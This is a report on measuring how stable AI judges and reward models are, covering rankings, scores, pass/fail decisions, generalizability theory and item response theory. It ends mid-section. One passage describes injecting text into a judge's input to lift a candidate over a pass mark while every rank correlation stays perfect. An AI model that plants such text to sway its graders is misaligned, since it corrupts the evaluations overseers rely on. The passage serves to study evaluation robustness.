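# Stable rankings, stable scores or stable decisions: how to measure the robustness of AI judges

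## What does an AI judge produce, and what could count as its being stable?

An AI judge is a model that grades the output of other models. People often ask language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, for things that have no answer key, such as a summary, advice or a long conversation. Human experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are fast and cheap, but they mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that this works badly for stories and instructional writing. So developers began to use language models for grading as well.

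The simplest kind of AI judge is the LLM (large language model) judge, an ordinary language model prompted to score, compare, or pass and fail other outputs, with no extra training. In Gu and colleagues' formal definition, the evaluation is whatever the model generates from the input joined to a context, which is often a prompt template. The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the measuring instrument. One well-known template, reprinted in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the answers' length and order, explain its view briefly, and end with a letter for the better answer or for a tie.

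A reward model is more specialised. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns a single number, and train the result on comparisons: for each prompt, people (or sometimes an automatic check) have marked one response as chosen and another as rejected. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

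Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices that people made. A two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101, because only the difference enters the formula.

The line between the two kinds has blurred. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that return only a number, those that also write a critique, and those that write only a critique, from which a program extracts the number. The paper's own model writes its grading principles, applies them, and gives each response a mark from 1 to 10, much as an LLM judge would. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists purpose-trained models and prompted general-purpose ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same table, and both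 sorts appear near the top. In this report, "AI judge" covers all of these.

### Scores, preferences, ranked lists and verdicts

An AI judge's output can take several forms. In pointwise (or absolute) scoring, the judge grades each response alone on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses, often with the option of a tie. In a ranked list, it orders several responses at once. A pass/fail decision can come from the judge's answer to a yes-or-no question or from comparing its score with a cutoff. Commercial tools support both categorical and numerical grading. Microsoft's documentation lists one grader that sorts text into categories, some of which count as passing, and another that returns a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's score grader takes a numerical range and has a setting for the pass threshold.

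A ranking can be made by sorting a judge's scores or by counting how often each response wins its comparisons. These are separate measurements, and the two rankings may differ even when the same model produces both. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a response with a score of 5 can lose a direct comparison to a response with a score of 4, and that a judge can place A over B and B over C without placing A over C.

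### Four uses

None of this matters until somebody acts on the output, and research on AI judges keeps returning to four ways of doing so.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case. A system generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Only which response wins matters, so a winning score of 38 has the same effect as one of 83.

A pass mark is a fixed score, and every candidate at or above it is accepted. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use such a threshold to decide which documents enter a review queue, or which ones another model receives as material for its answer. A quota instead accepts a fixed number or share of the highest-ranked candidates, whatever their scores. This means a quota always accepts some candidates, while a pass mark may accept all of them or none.

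Leaderboards rank systems rather than single responses, so each rank combines many of the judge's verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) examines three benchmarks, including Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, each system answers 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Systems are ranked by win rate, with a tie counted as half a win.

The last use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model in training generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's documentation describes the same process with a prompted grader instead of the reward model. The weight updates are calculated directly from the scores, so the scores' size can matter as well as their order.

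### Order, scores and decisions

Suppose a judge scores five candidates 62, 66, 71, 74 and 83, and the pass mark is 70. Then something about the judge changes, and every score rises by 5.

| Candidate | Score before | Outcome | Score after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | fail | 67 | fail |
| B | 66 | fail | 71 | pass |
| C | 71 | pass | 76 | pass |
| D | 74 | pass | 79 | pass |
| E | 83 | pass | 88 | pass |

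Whether the judge was stable depends on which output we look at. Its ranking of the candidates did not change at all, but its scores were off by 5 points for every candidate. Four out of five candidates kept the same pass or fail outcome, while B went from rejected to accepted without getting any better. Rankings, scores and decisions each have their own kind of stability, with its own measures.

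Rank-order stability is the degree to which candidates keep their order after a disturbance. Spearman's correlation is the correlation between the candidates' ranks before and after the disturbance. Kendall's correlation, written τ, is the number of pairs of candidates that kept their order minus the number that reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Both equal 1 when the order is unchanged, as in the table, and −1 when it is exactly reversed. If A, B and C keep their old scores while D rises from 74 to 79 and E falls from 83 to 78, one of the ten pairs reverses. Kendall's τ is then (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and Spearman's correlation is 0.9.

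Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because without ties (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that reversed. Ayyagari reports a τ between 0.42 and 0.64 for the Arena-Hard rankings that a Gemini judge and two Claude Sonnet judges produced, which means the judges put roughly 18% to 29% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders.

Both correlations ignore the level of the scores and the gaps between them, so a 5-point rise in every score leaves them unchanged. They also give a reversal at the top the same weight as a reversal between neighbours at the bottom, though in best-of-five selection the swap of D and E changes the winner and a swap of A and B does not. Ayyagari similarly objects that an average over a whole leaderboard can hide changes among the leaders when the lower ranks remain in agreement.

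Absolute score stability is the degree to which each candidate keeps its numerical score. The mean shift averages the changes with their signs, and the mean absolute change averages their sizes. Both are 5 in the table. The mean shift can miss changes entirely if they cancel. In the case where D and E trade places, it is 0, because +5 and −5 cancel, while the mean absolute change is 2. But the mean absolute change can be the same for a uniform rise as for a mix of rises and falls that reorders the candidates, and neither measure shows whether any candidate crossed the pass mark.

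An average can also hide a loss of resolution. A judge's resolution is how finely its scores separate candidates, and it falls when the judge gives many candidates the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. One new version gave 93% of 300 proposals an identical score. Its mean moved 0.45 standard deviations towards leniency, which looks like a modest change even though the judge had nearly stopped distinguishing between proposals.

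Decision stability is the share of candidates whose outcome (passed, chosen, rejected) stays the same. Its complement is the flip rate, which is 20% in the table, or one candidate in five. Researchers count flips across repeated runs in different ways, so a flip rate is nearly useless for comparison without its definition. Ayyagari takes every pair of runs on an item and computes the share of pairs that disagree, counting a change from a win to a tie as a full flip. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, computes the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If ten runs split seven to three, the majority method gives a flip rate of 30%, while the pairwise method gives 47%, because 21 of the 45 pairs disagree.

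For quota selection, Ayyagari uses top-K instability, the probability that the set of the K highest-ranked systems changes between two runs. Changes in order within that set do not count.

Flip rates ignore the size of a change, so B counts as one flip whether its new score is 71 or 99. They also leave out direction, although wrongly admitting a candidate and wrongly rejecting one can have very different consequences. The rate also depends on the cutoff. The same rise of 5 points flips nobody when the pass mark is 60 but flips both C and D when it is 75. A flip rate therefore describes a judge together with a particular set of candidates and a particular cutoff, and it generalizes poorly to other sets. The rise of 5 points is a monotone change, meaning one that never reverses the order of two candidates, but such a change can still move candidates across a fixed cutoff.

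All these measures compare one set of a judge's outputs with another. None compares them with a reference label, which is the verdict, from a human or another source, that researchers use to measure accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge who always picked whichever response came first would repeat itself perfectly while being as biased as a judge can be.

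### What disturbs a judge

The mildest disturbance is to run the same judge again on the same input. Ayyagari did this ten times with four judges on one cloud platform, holding the model version fixed and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Verdicts still changed, at rates between 0.13% and 9.7% depending on the judge. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI models fifty times per question at the default temperature and got an average flip rate of 13.6%. The rate varied widely by question, with roughly a third never flipping and more than a quarter flipping over 20% of the time. The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because Yagubyan used only 29 questions, with deliberately well-matched answers, and counted flips differently.

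Every other disturbance adds to this noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that label text as safe or unsafe, first reruns an identical prompt three times to measure how often the verdicts disagree. It then attributes to an intervention only the flips beyond that baseline. Without this step, a study can easily attribute flips to a new prompt that would also have occurred with the old one.

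The next disturbance is rewording the prompt. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and a different structure, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Each majority came from twenty runs, which should remove much of the rerun noise, though chance can still decide close cases. Changing the rubric, the list of criteria, goes further because it may alter what the judge is supposed to value. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the effect of each such intervention as a part shared by the whole panel of judges plus a deviation for each judge. Adding judges to the panel can average out the deviations but not the shared part.

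Features of presentation such as length, style and the order of the candidates should also make no difference to a judge's output. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that reversing the order of two responses changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the stronger MiniMax models. Frohmann and colleagues shuffled the documents given to judges that score many documents in one prompt. Five judges with almost equal ranking quality differed considerably in how much shuffling changed the set of documents that passed a threshold. Between one shuffle and another, these sets overlapped by 84% for the steadiest judge and 66% for the least steady.

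Operators also replace the judge, usually because its maker has released a new version. Sometimes the replacement has little effect. In *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), three judges scored the outputs of three AI systems at slightly different levels but ranked the systems in the same order. This is weak evidence of stability, since three systems can be ranked in only six ways. Zhang and Yang found that replacing a judge can change the level of the scores, the order of the candidates or the resolution, and that each change needs a different fix.

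Deliberate manipulation differs from the other disturbances because someone chooses it for its effect. Zhang and Yang cite earlier work in which text injected into the judge's input changed its scores. In the five-candidate example, if a planted sentence raises B from 66 to the pass mark of 70, B passes but still ranks below C at 71, so every rank correlation remains exactly 1. This is a rank-preserving attack, meaning a manipulation that changes scores without changing the order of the candidates.

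## When does one kind of stability guarantee another?

The planted sentence that lifts B over the pass mark shows that a perfect rank correlation does not guarantee stable decisions. Some guarantees between the three kinds of stability do hold, and most can be proved with arithmetic alone. If no score changes, neither the order nor any outcome can change. Scores nearly always change a little, so an operator needs to know how far they can move before the order or an outcome changes.

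### Margins

Let e be the largest change in any candidate's score, up or down. At worst, the higher-scoring candidate in a pair drops by e and the lower one rises by e, which shrinks the gap between them by 2e. Two candidates therefore keep their order if their original scores differ by more than 2e. A pass mark is fixed, so a candidate still passes or fails as before if its original score is more than e from the mark.

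The five candidates from before scored 62, 66, 71, 74 and 83, with a pass mark of 70. The smallest gap is the 3 points between C and D, so the ranking cannot change as long as e stays below 1.5. But C is only 1 point above the pass mark, so if e is 1.4, C can drop to 69.6 and fail. If the pass mark is instead 68.5, midway between B and C, an e of 2 cannot change any pass or fail decision, but C and D may trade places.

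Under a quota, only the gap at the boundary matters. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), a paper on ranking language models from sparse comparisons, proves that the top K stay the same if the gap between places K and K+1 exceeds twice the largest error in any score. The proof is the argument for pairs again, since every selected candidate leads every rejected one by at least that gap. For the five candidates, the tolerance depends heavily on the number of places:

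| Places | Last one in | First one out | Gap | Selection is safe while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (83) | D (74) | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | D (74) | C (71) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | C (71) | B (66) | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | B (66) | A (62) | 4 | 2 |

A judge whose scores vary by 4 points is stable enough to pick the best of these five but not the best two.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be very pessimistic. When every score rose by 5, 2e was 10, more than any gap between neighbours, yet no pair reversed because order depends only on the differences between scores. Each change can be split into a part c that all candidates share and an individual deviation of at most d. The order of a pair is then safe when the gap exceeds 2d, however large c is. A pass or fail decision is safe when the score's distance from the pass mark exceeds |c| + d. A judge that becomes more lenient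 towards everyone has a large c and a small d, which does little harm to a ranking but can change who passes.

A judge's errors are also partly random, so any bound e holds only with some probability, and the largest error in a big pool is larger than a typical one. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) calls the error in individual scores a fundamental bottleneck, because nobody can separate the items in places K and K+1 unless the gap between their scores exceeds the combined error of the two scores.

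*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) shows how large a gap in scores must be for noisy comparisons to identify the top k of n candidates. A candidate's score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, and each pair gets r chances to meet, each with probability p. Counting wins finds the right top k almost every time if the gap between the kth and (k+1)th scores is at least 8 × √(log n / npr). If the gap may be as small as a seventh of that root, every method will fail at least one time in seven on some set of candidates. The two constants are too far apart for the result to be much use in setting an exact number of comparisons, but it does show how that number grows as the gap shrinks. Since npr is roughly the number of comparisons per candidate, a gap half as wide needs four times as many comparisons.

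Engineers routinely apply the margin for pass marks. JCGM (2012), an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement, distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value and calls the interval between them a guard band. Suppose an operator trusts scores to within 2 points and wants to accept nobody whose undisturbed score is below 70. The operator can accept only candidates who score 72 or more, so C, at 71, fails even if its score is exactly right. The guide treats wrong acceptance and wrong rejection as risks to balance against each other, and it also lists measuring again as a possible decision. For an AI judge, that would mean rescoring the candidates near the mark or referring them to a person.

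### Every quota and every pass mark

Without ties, two rankings are identical exactly when they select the same candidates at every quota size. The ranking determines who is in the top k. Conversely, anyone who knows the selection at every quota size can rebuild the ranking, because the candidate in third place, for example, is the one who is in the top three but not the top two. Shah and Wainwright use this equivalence to extend their result from top-k sets to full rankings.

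Scores and pass marks have the same relationship. A candidate's score is the highest pass mark it would meet, so if outcomes are identical at every pass mark, scores are identical too, and vice versa.

Both equivalences cover every possible quota or pass mark, while an operator usually has only one. A candidate that falls from second place to fifth is no longer selected at quotas of two, three or four, but its outcome stays the same at all others. If B's score rises from 66 to 71, its outcome changes only at pass marks above 66 and up to 71. On a scale from 0 to 100, the flip rate averaged over all possible pass marks therefore equals the mean absolute change in score divided by 100. For the uniform rise of 5 points, that average is 5%, but the flip rate at the mark of 70 was 20%.

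Stable scores do not guarantee stable decisions when responses tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to pick at random, and the expected quality of its pick is about 0.74. The judge could give the same scores on every run while the chosen response kept changing.

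A monotone change of scale that creates no ties never alters which response wins best-of-n. Landesberg proves this as a lemma, and the same reasoning applies to any quota. With a pass mark, such a change has the same effect as moving the mark. For example, if the mark is 70, adding 5 to every score accepts the same candidates as lowering the mark to 65.

If the order of candidates stays the same and there are no ties, those who pass are always the top of the same list, and only their number can change. All the decisions that change therefore go in one direction, and their number equals the change in the number of passes. An operator who resets the pass mark to restore the old pass rate also restores every old decision. None of this is guaranteed once pairs of candidates start to change order.

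Zhang and Yang's data show that the same correction can reduce disagreement at a fixed acceptance mark without affecting the selection of a top fraction. They had two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, score 220 research proposals, and the models disagreed about 32.7% of them at an acceptance mark of 6. Zhang and Yang then fitted a monotone map from the old scores to the new ones on a separate set of proposals. Applying the map reduced disagreement at the mark to 19.1%. It made no difference to the selection of the top 30%, because a monotone map preserves the order of the proposals. The remaining disagreement at the mark is a sign that the new model did more than shift the scale, though rerun noise and an imperfect map probably account for some of it.

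### How many outcomes a uniform shift changes

When every score rises by c points, the candidates who cross a pass mark t are those who were less than c points short of it, or exactly c short. If F(t) is the share of candidates scoring below t, then

share that crosses = F(t) − F(t − c) ≈ (density of scores at t) × c

where the density is the share of candidates per point of score. The approximation works best when c is small and the density is fairly flat around the mark.

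Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is one standard deviation above the mean. About 15.9% of candidates pass. If every score then rises by 3 points, the mark is only 0.7 standard deviations above the new mean, and 24.2% pass, although the ranking is unchanged. The density at the mark is about 2.4% of candidates per point, so the approximation predicts an increase of 7.3 percentage points. The true increase is 8.3 percentage points, because the candidates who cross the mark come from just below it, where the density is higher.

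The position of the mark matters as much as the size of the shift:

| Pass mark | Pass rate before | Pass rate after +3 | Outcomes changed | Share of those accepted who failed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50.0% | 61.8% | 11.8% | 19% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 34% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 49% |

The flip rate falls as the mark gets stricter, but at the strictest mark in the table, almost half of the accepted candidates would have failed before the shift. The flip rate is low there because it is calculated over all candidates, including the many who would fail with or without the shift. For strict marks, it makes sense to report the change among accepted candidates too.

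School testing has the same problem. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, explains that when a single-peaked distribution of scores moves up, pupils cross a cutoff faster as the peak approaches it and more slowly once the peak has passed. Real shifts are also rarely uniform, so even the direction of the trend can depend on the cutoff. In a national reading test for American fourth-graders, the change in the share of Arizona pupils above the cutoff between 2003 and 2005 ranged from a rise of 1 percentage point to a fall of 2, depending on which of three cutoffs Ho used. The share above a cutoff can also change when the average score does not. Eduwonkette (2008), in *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement*, points to a New York English test on which the average score was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, while the share of proficient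 pupils rose from 68% to 71%.

The density approximation also works when scores move in different directions, provided the changes are unrelated to the scores. The flip rate is then roughly the density at the mark times the mean absolute change. Take the same normal distribution and the mark one standard deviation above the mean, and suppose that a coin toss decides whether each candidate gains or loses 3 points. For a large pool, the two disturbances compare as follows:

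| | Every score +3 | Each score +3 or −3 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.84 |
| Pass rate at the fixed mark | 15.9% → 24.2% | 15.9% → 16.9% |
| Outcomes changed at the fixed mark | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Members replaced under a quota of the top 15.9% | none | 22% |

At the pass mark, the uniform shift changes slightly more outcomes than the random disturbance, even though it leaves the ranking intact and the random disturbance scrambles it. Under the quota, the uniform shift changes no outcomes, while the random disturbance replaces more than a fifth of the people chosen. An operator who monitors only the pass rate would catch the uniform shift but could easily miss the random disturbance, and the reverse is true for one who monitors only the rank correlation.

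### Same order, different selection

The uniform rise in scores is the simplest case in which the ranking stays the same but the selection changes. The selection changes only because the pass mark is fixed. If there are three places to fill instead, the selection from the five-candidate pool is C, D and E both before and after the rise.

Raising only B's score, as the planted sentence did, has the same effect. If B goes from 66 to 70.5, it passes but stays in fourth place. The mean absolute change is only 0.9 points, but the flip rate is still 20%, as it was when all five scores rose by 5.

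This works only for the highest-scoring candidate below the mark. Raising only A, from 62 to 70, would move it above B and lower the correlation. A perfect correlation therefore rules out most manipulations of one candidate, but not manipulations of several together. For example, raising A to 70.2 and B to 70.5 lets all five candidates pass without changing their order. Experiments are needed to measure how often real manipulations have this effect.

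Neither of these cases affects quotas, but quotas have a weakness when the pool combines groups. Suppose group X has candidates with scores of 60 and 70, group Y has candidates with 66 and 72, and there are two places. The places go to the 72 from Y and the 70 from X. If the judge then inflates group Y's scores by 5, to 71 and 77, both places go to Y, even though the order within each group hasn't changed.

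The correlation within each group is still 1, but Kendall's τ across all four items is 0.67 because one of the six pairs has reversed. An audit that checks the groups separately and averages the results would report perfect stability. Groups like these arise when different batches are scored by different judges or with different prompts, or when a judge becomes more generous to one style of writing. Reward models have similar arbitrary offsets between prompts because their training compares only responses to the same prompt. A stable ranking guarantees stable decisions under a quota only if the ranking covers the whole pool from which the operator selects.

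Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study this problem with human reviewers. They assume that each reviewer turns a paper's true quality into a score through an unknown increasing function. One reviewer might use only scores from 0.6 to 1, and another only scores from 0 to 0.4. If each reviews one of two papers, the rankings don't show which paper is better, and choosing the higher score may favour the paper with the more lenient reviewer. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss in this case.

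A randomised rule can do better than guessing which of two papers is better, even when the two reviewers use different scales. It assigns one paper to each reviewer at random, then picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the better paper gets the lenient reviewer, it scores higher by 0.8. If it gets the strict reviewer, it scores lower by 0.4. The rule is therefore more likely to pick the higher-scored paper when that paper is the better one. With one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, it is right about 54% of the time in this example. Scores from different scales therefore carry some information, but much less than scores from a single judge.

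### Same correlation, different consequences

Conversely, two disturbances can have the same rank correlation but different effects on the selection. Suppose the top two of the five candidates, E and D, are selected. If C and D swap ranks, C is selected instead of D. If A and B swap ranks, the selection doesn't change. Kendall's τ is 0.8 in both cases, since one of the ten pairs has reversed.

One remedy is to give reversals near the top more weight, as *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) does. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which first place has weight 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, and a pair's weight is the sum of its members' weights in both rankings. With these weights, swapping second and third gives a correlation of 0.82, and swapping fourth and fifth gives 0.90. That is an improvement, but swapping first and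 second gives 0.67, the lowest of the three, even though the same two candidates are still chosen. Weights that decline gradually down the list do not match a quota, which divides chosen candidates from rejected ones at a single place.

Larger pools allow much more extreme cases. If the top ten of 100 candidates are chosen, and those ranked 4 to 10 swap places as a block with those ranked 11 to 17, seven of the ten chosen candidates change. Kendall's τ is still 0.98, because only 49 of the 4,950 pairs have reversed, one for each combination of a candidate who left and a candidate who entered. If the original order is instead completely reversed within the top ten and within the other ninety, Kendall's τ drops to −0.64, but the same ten candidates are chosen.

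Real judges will rarely behave like either of these constructions, because random errors spread reversals across the whole ranking. Even so, judges with similar correlations can differ in how much of their top group changes. Zhang and Yang had judges score the same 220 proposals twice to see how much the judges changed without any new version. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had a τ of 0.82 between its two passes, and 11% of its top 30% changed. GPT-5.5 had practically the same τ, but 18% of its top 30% changed. The top 30% is 66 proposals, so the difference is about five proposals, and chance or the handling of tied scores could explain part of it.

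A rank correlation alone therefore can't estimate the risk of a wrong selection. An operator also needs to know the selection rule and how the scores are distributed around its cutoff. For a quota, the risk depends on the gap between the last candidate selected and the first one rejected, and on how much scores shift relative to one another. For a pass mark, it depends on how many candidates score close to the mark and on the full shift in their scores, including any part they all share.

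## What does test theory say about rankings, scores and pass marks?

In educational measurement, test theorists have long distinguished between a shift in scores that all candidates share and the deviations of individual candidates, because human examiners cause both. They use separate reliability coefficients for rankings and for actual scores, and researchers have recently begun to calculate both for AI judges. Some of these coefficients depend about as much on the answers being judged as on the judge.

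### Relative and absolute error

Classical test theory divides an observed score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory divides the error further, by source. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, credits its defining treatment to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. In the simplest design every rater scores every candidate, and each score is a sum of four parts:

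score = overall average + candidate effect + rater effect + remainder

The candidate effect is the difference between the candidate's average across all possible raters and the overall average. The rater effect is how severe or lenient a rater is towards everyone. The remainder contains random noise and the interaction, which is a rater's liking or dislike for particular candidates. One round of scoring can't separate these two. The variance of each part is called its variance component.

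When the same raters score everybody, only the remainder can disturb the ranking, while severity and the remainder both disturb the actual scores. If n raters score each candidate and the operator averages their scores, the error variances are:

relative error = interaction variance / n

absolute error = (rater variance + interaction variance) / n

Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, recommend relative error when the interest is in rank order and absolute error when it is in the scores themselves. Each has its own coefficient between 0 and 1:

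generalizability coefficient = candidate variance / (candidate variance + relative error)

Phi = candidate variance / (candidate variance + absolute error)

Phi is also called the dependability coefficient. Suppose the candidate variance is 4, the rater variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 1. If one rater scores every candidate, the generalizability coefficient is 4/5 = 0.80 and Phi is 4/6 = 0.67. With two raters they rise to 0.89 and 0.80. If each candidate instead gets a different rater, differences in rater severity also affect the comparison between candidates, so 0.67 is the right figure for the ranking too.

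Many researchers know the generalizability coefficient and Phi as intraclass correlations. For a single rater, the generalizability coefficient equals the consistency form and Phi equals the absolute-agreement form. *Intraclass correlation* derives the consistency form by removing rater-bias variance from the denominator. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* pairs consistency with quotas and absolute agreement with pass marks. It also notes that Cronbach's alpha, probably the best-known reliability coefficient, measures only consistency.

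The consistency form is stricter than a rank correlation, however, because it also requires the gaps between candidates to stay the same. If one judge scores five candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the order is identical and Kendall's τ is 1, but the consistency coefficient is only 0.80 because the second judge's narrower range counts as interaction. A generalizability coefficient can therefore be low even when no candidates change places.

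### What counts as a repetition

A reliability coefficient describes how consistent scores would be if somebody repeated the measurement, so its value depends on what may change between repetitions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that no definition of a repetition is universally correct and that the choice depends on how people will use the scores. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants would keep their rank order on different questions, possibly on another day. Coefficient alpha from a single sitting doesn't account for the change of day, so it will probably overstate the reliability.

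Brennan shows how much this choice can matter with a hypothetical writing exam that has three essay prompts and two raters. If a repetition would use new prompts and new raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and Phi is 0.68. If the prompts stay the same, the same data give 0.88 and 0.86, because a candidate's knack for those three prompts then counts as ability rather than error.

Generalizability theory also has a coefficient for pass marks, Phi(lambda), where lambda is the mark. If D is the distance between the average score and the mark, then

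Phi(lambda) = (candidate variance + D²) / (candidate variance + D² + absolute error)

In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, Phi(lambda) is 0.67 when the pass mark equals the average score, 0.80 when the mark is 2 points away and 0.91 when it is 4 points away. The increase makes some sense, since fewer candidates usually score close to a mark far from the average, but the rater is equally good in all three cases.

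### What researchers found with AI graders

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven AI raters on the writing tasks of the AP Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty students wrote two stories and two email replies each, and every rater scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for the AI raters.

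The AI raters were more alike in severity than the human raters. The variance between raters was 0.036 for AI and 0.091 for humans on the story tasks, and 0 and 0.096 on the email tasks. But the AI raters were weaker at ordering students. The variance component that combines the three-way interaction of student, task and rater with random noise was more than four times as large for AI raters as for human raters on both types of task.

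Song and colleagues concentrate on the generalizability coefficient, but Phi can also be calculated from their variance components. On the story tasks, with two raters and two tasks, the generalizability coefficient was 0.755 for humans and 0.646 for AI, while Phi is about 0.6 for both. The human raters' advantage in ranking nearly disappears for actual scores because human scores varied more with rater severity and task difficulty. On the email tasks, humans still have the higher Phi, at about 0.63 compared with 0.48 for AI. With two human raters and 30 students, all these estimates are rough, especially the one for human severity.

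*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used far more data and found a large difference in severity. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The strictest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Yet each judge's scores correlated about equally with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56.

Sunkavalli's variance components give both coefficients for a single score from a randomly chosen judge:

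| | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relative (ranking the essays) | 0.72 | 75 points |
| Absolute (the scores themselves) | 0.60 | 98 points |

Sunkavalli also calculated a coefficient that counts only variation between reruns of the same judge as error. On this measure, nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single run. Averaging more runs would raise the coefficient but would not correct for a judge's severity, because a strict judge is strict in every run. Averaging one score from each of three different judges would raise the absolute coefficient from 0.60 to about 0.82.

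Even a study that varies the judge can't detect errors that all the judges share, because those errors become part of the candidate's average across judges, which the theory takes as the true score. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons under several prompts, then checked the ratings against an outside criterion, how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error.

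### A hidden quality behind the ratings

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, took a different approach. Item response theory is the branch of test theory that estimates a pupil's hidden ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In this study, the responses under judgment take the place of the pupils, and different wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The model gives the probability that a response receives a rating of at least k:

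P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

Here θ is the hidden quality of the response and α is how sharply the prompt separates good responses from bad ones. Each rating level has its own threshold β, the quality at which a response has an even chance of getting that rating or a higher one. A response has the same θ under every wording of the prompt, but each wording has its own α and β. A wording that makes the judge harsher raises the thresholds, so its harshness doesn't count as error in θ.

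Choi and colleagues tested seven models at temperature zero with an original prompt and three slight variations, which added typing errors, added line breaks or replaced some words with synonyms. They calculated two main measures. Prompt consistency is how much the spread of quality within each rating varies from one wording to another, and they accept values below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They require a value of at least 0.7 and write that a model with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

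No model met both thresholds on every criterion. When the models judged images, prompt consistency was poor (0.16 to 1.32), although marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges are sensitive to prompt wording but rank images reliably once the prompt is fixed. The lowest reliabilities, 0.34 to 0.53 across all seven models, came from a yes-or-no rating of whether a chat reply was understandable. Since the seven models came from four developers and all failed on this criterion, the cause is more likely to be the criterion or the replies than the models.

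### The reliability of a perfect scorer

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested how much such coefficients depend on the judge by calculating each one twice, first from a judge's verdicts and then from verdicts known to be correct. If the correct verdicts give nearly the same value, the coefficient can't be a measure of the judge's accuracy.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Many of the missing claims were replaced with decoys, which were sentences on the same subject with different content. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to say whether each claim was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and it got 4.72% of the verdicts on those answers wrong. Nearly all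 its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of those present.

The first coefficient was KR-20, the Kuder-Richardson formula from 1937, which is a version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items. It measures how far the items on a test go together, so that someone who gets one right tends to get the others right too:

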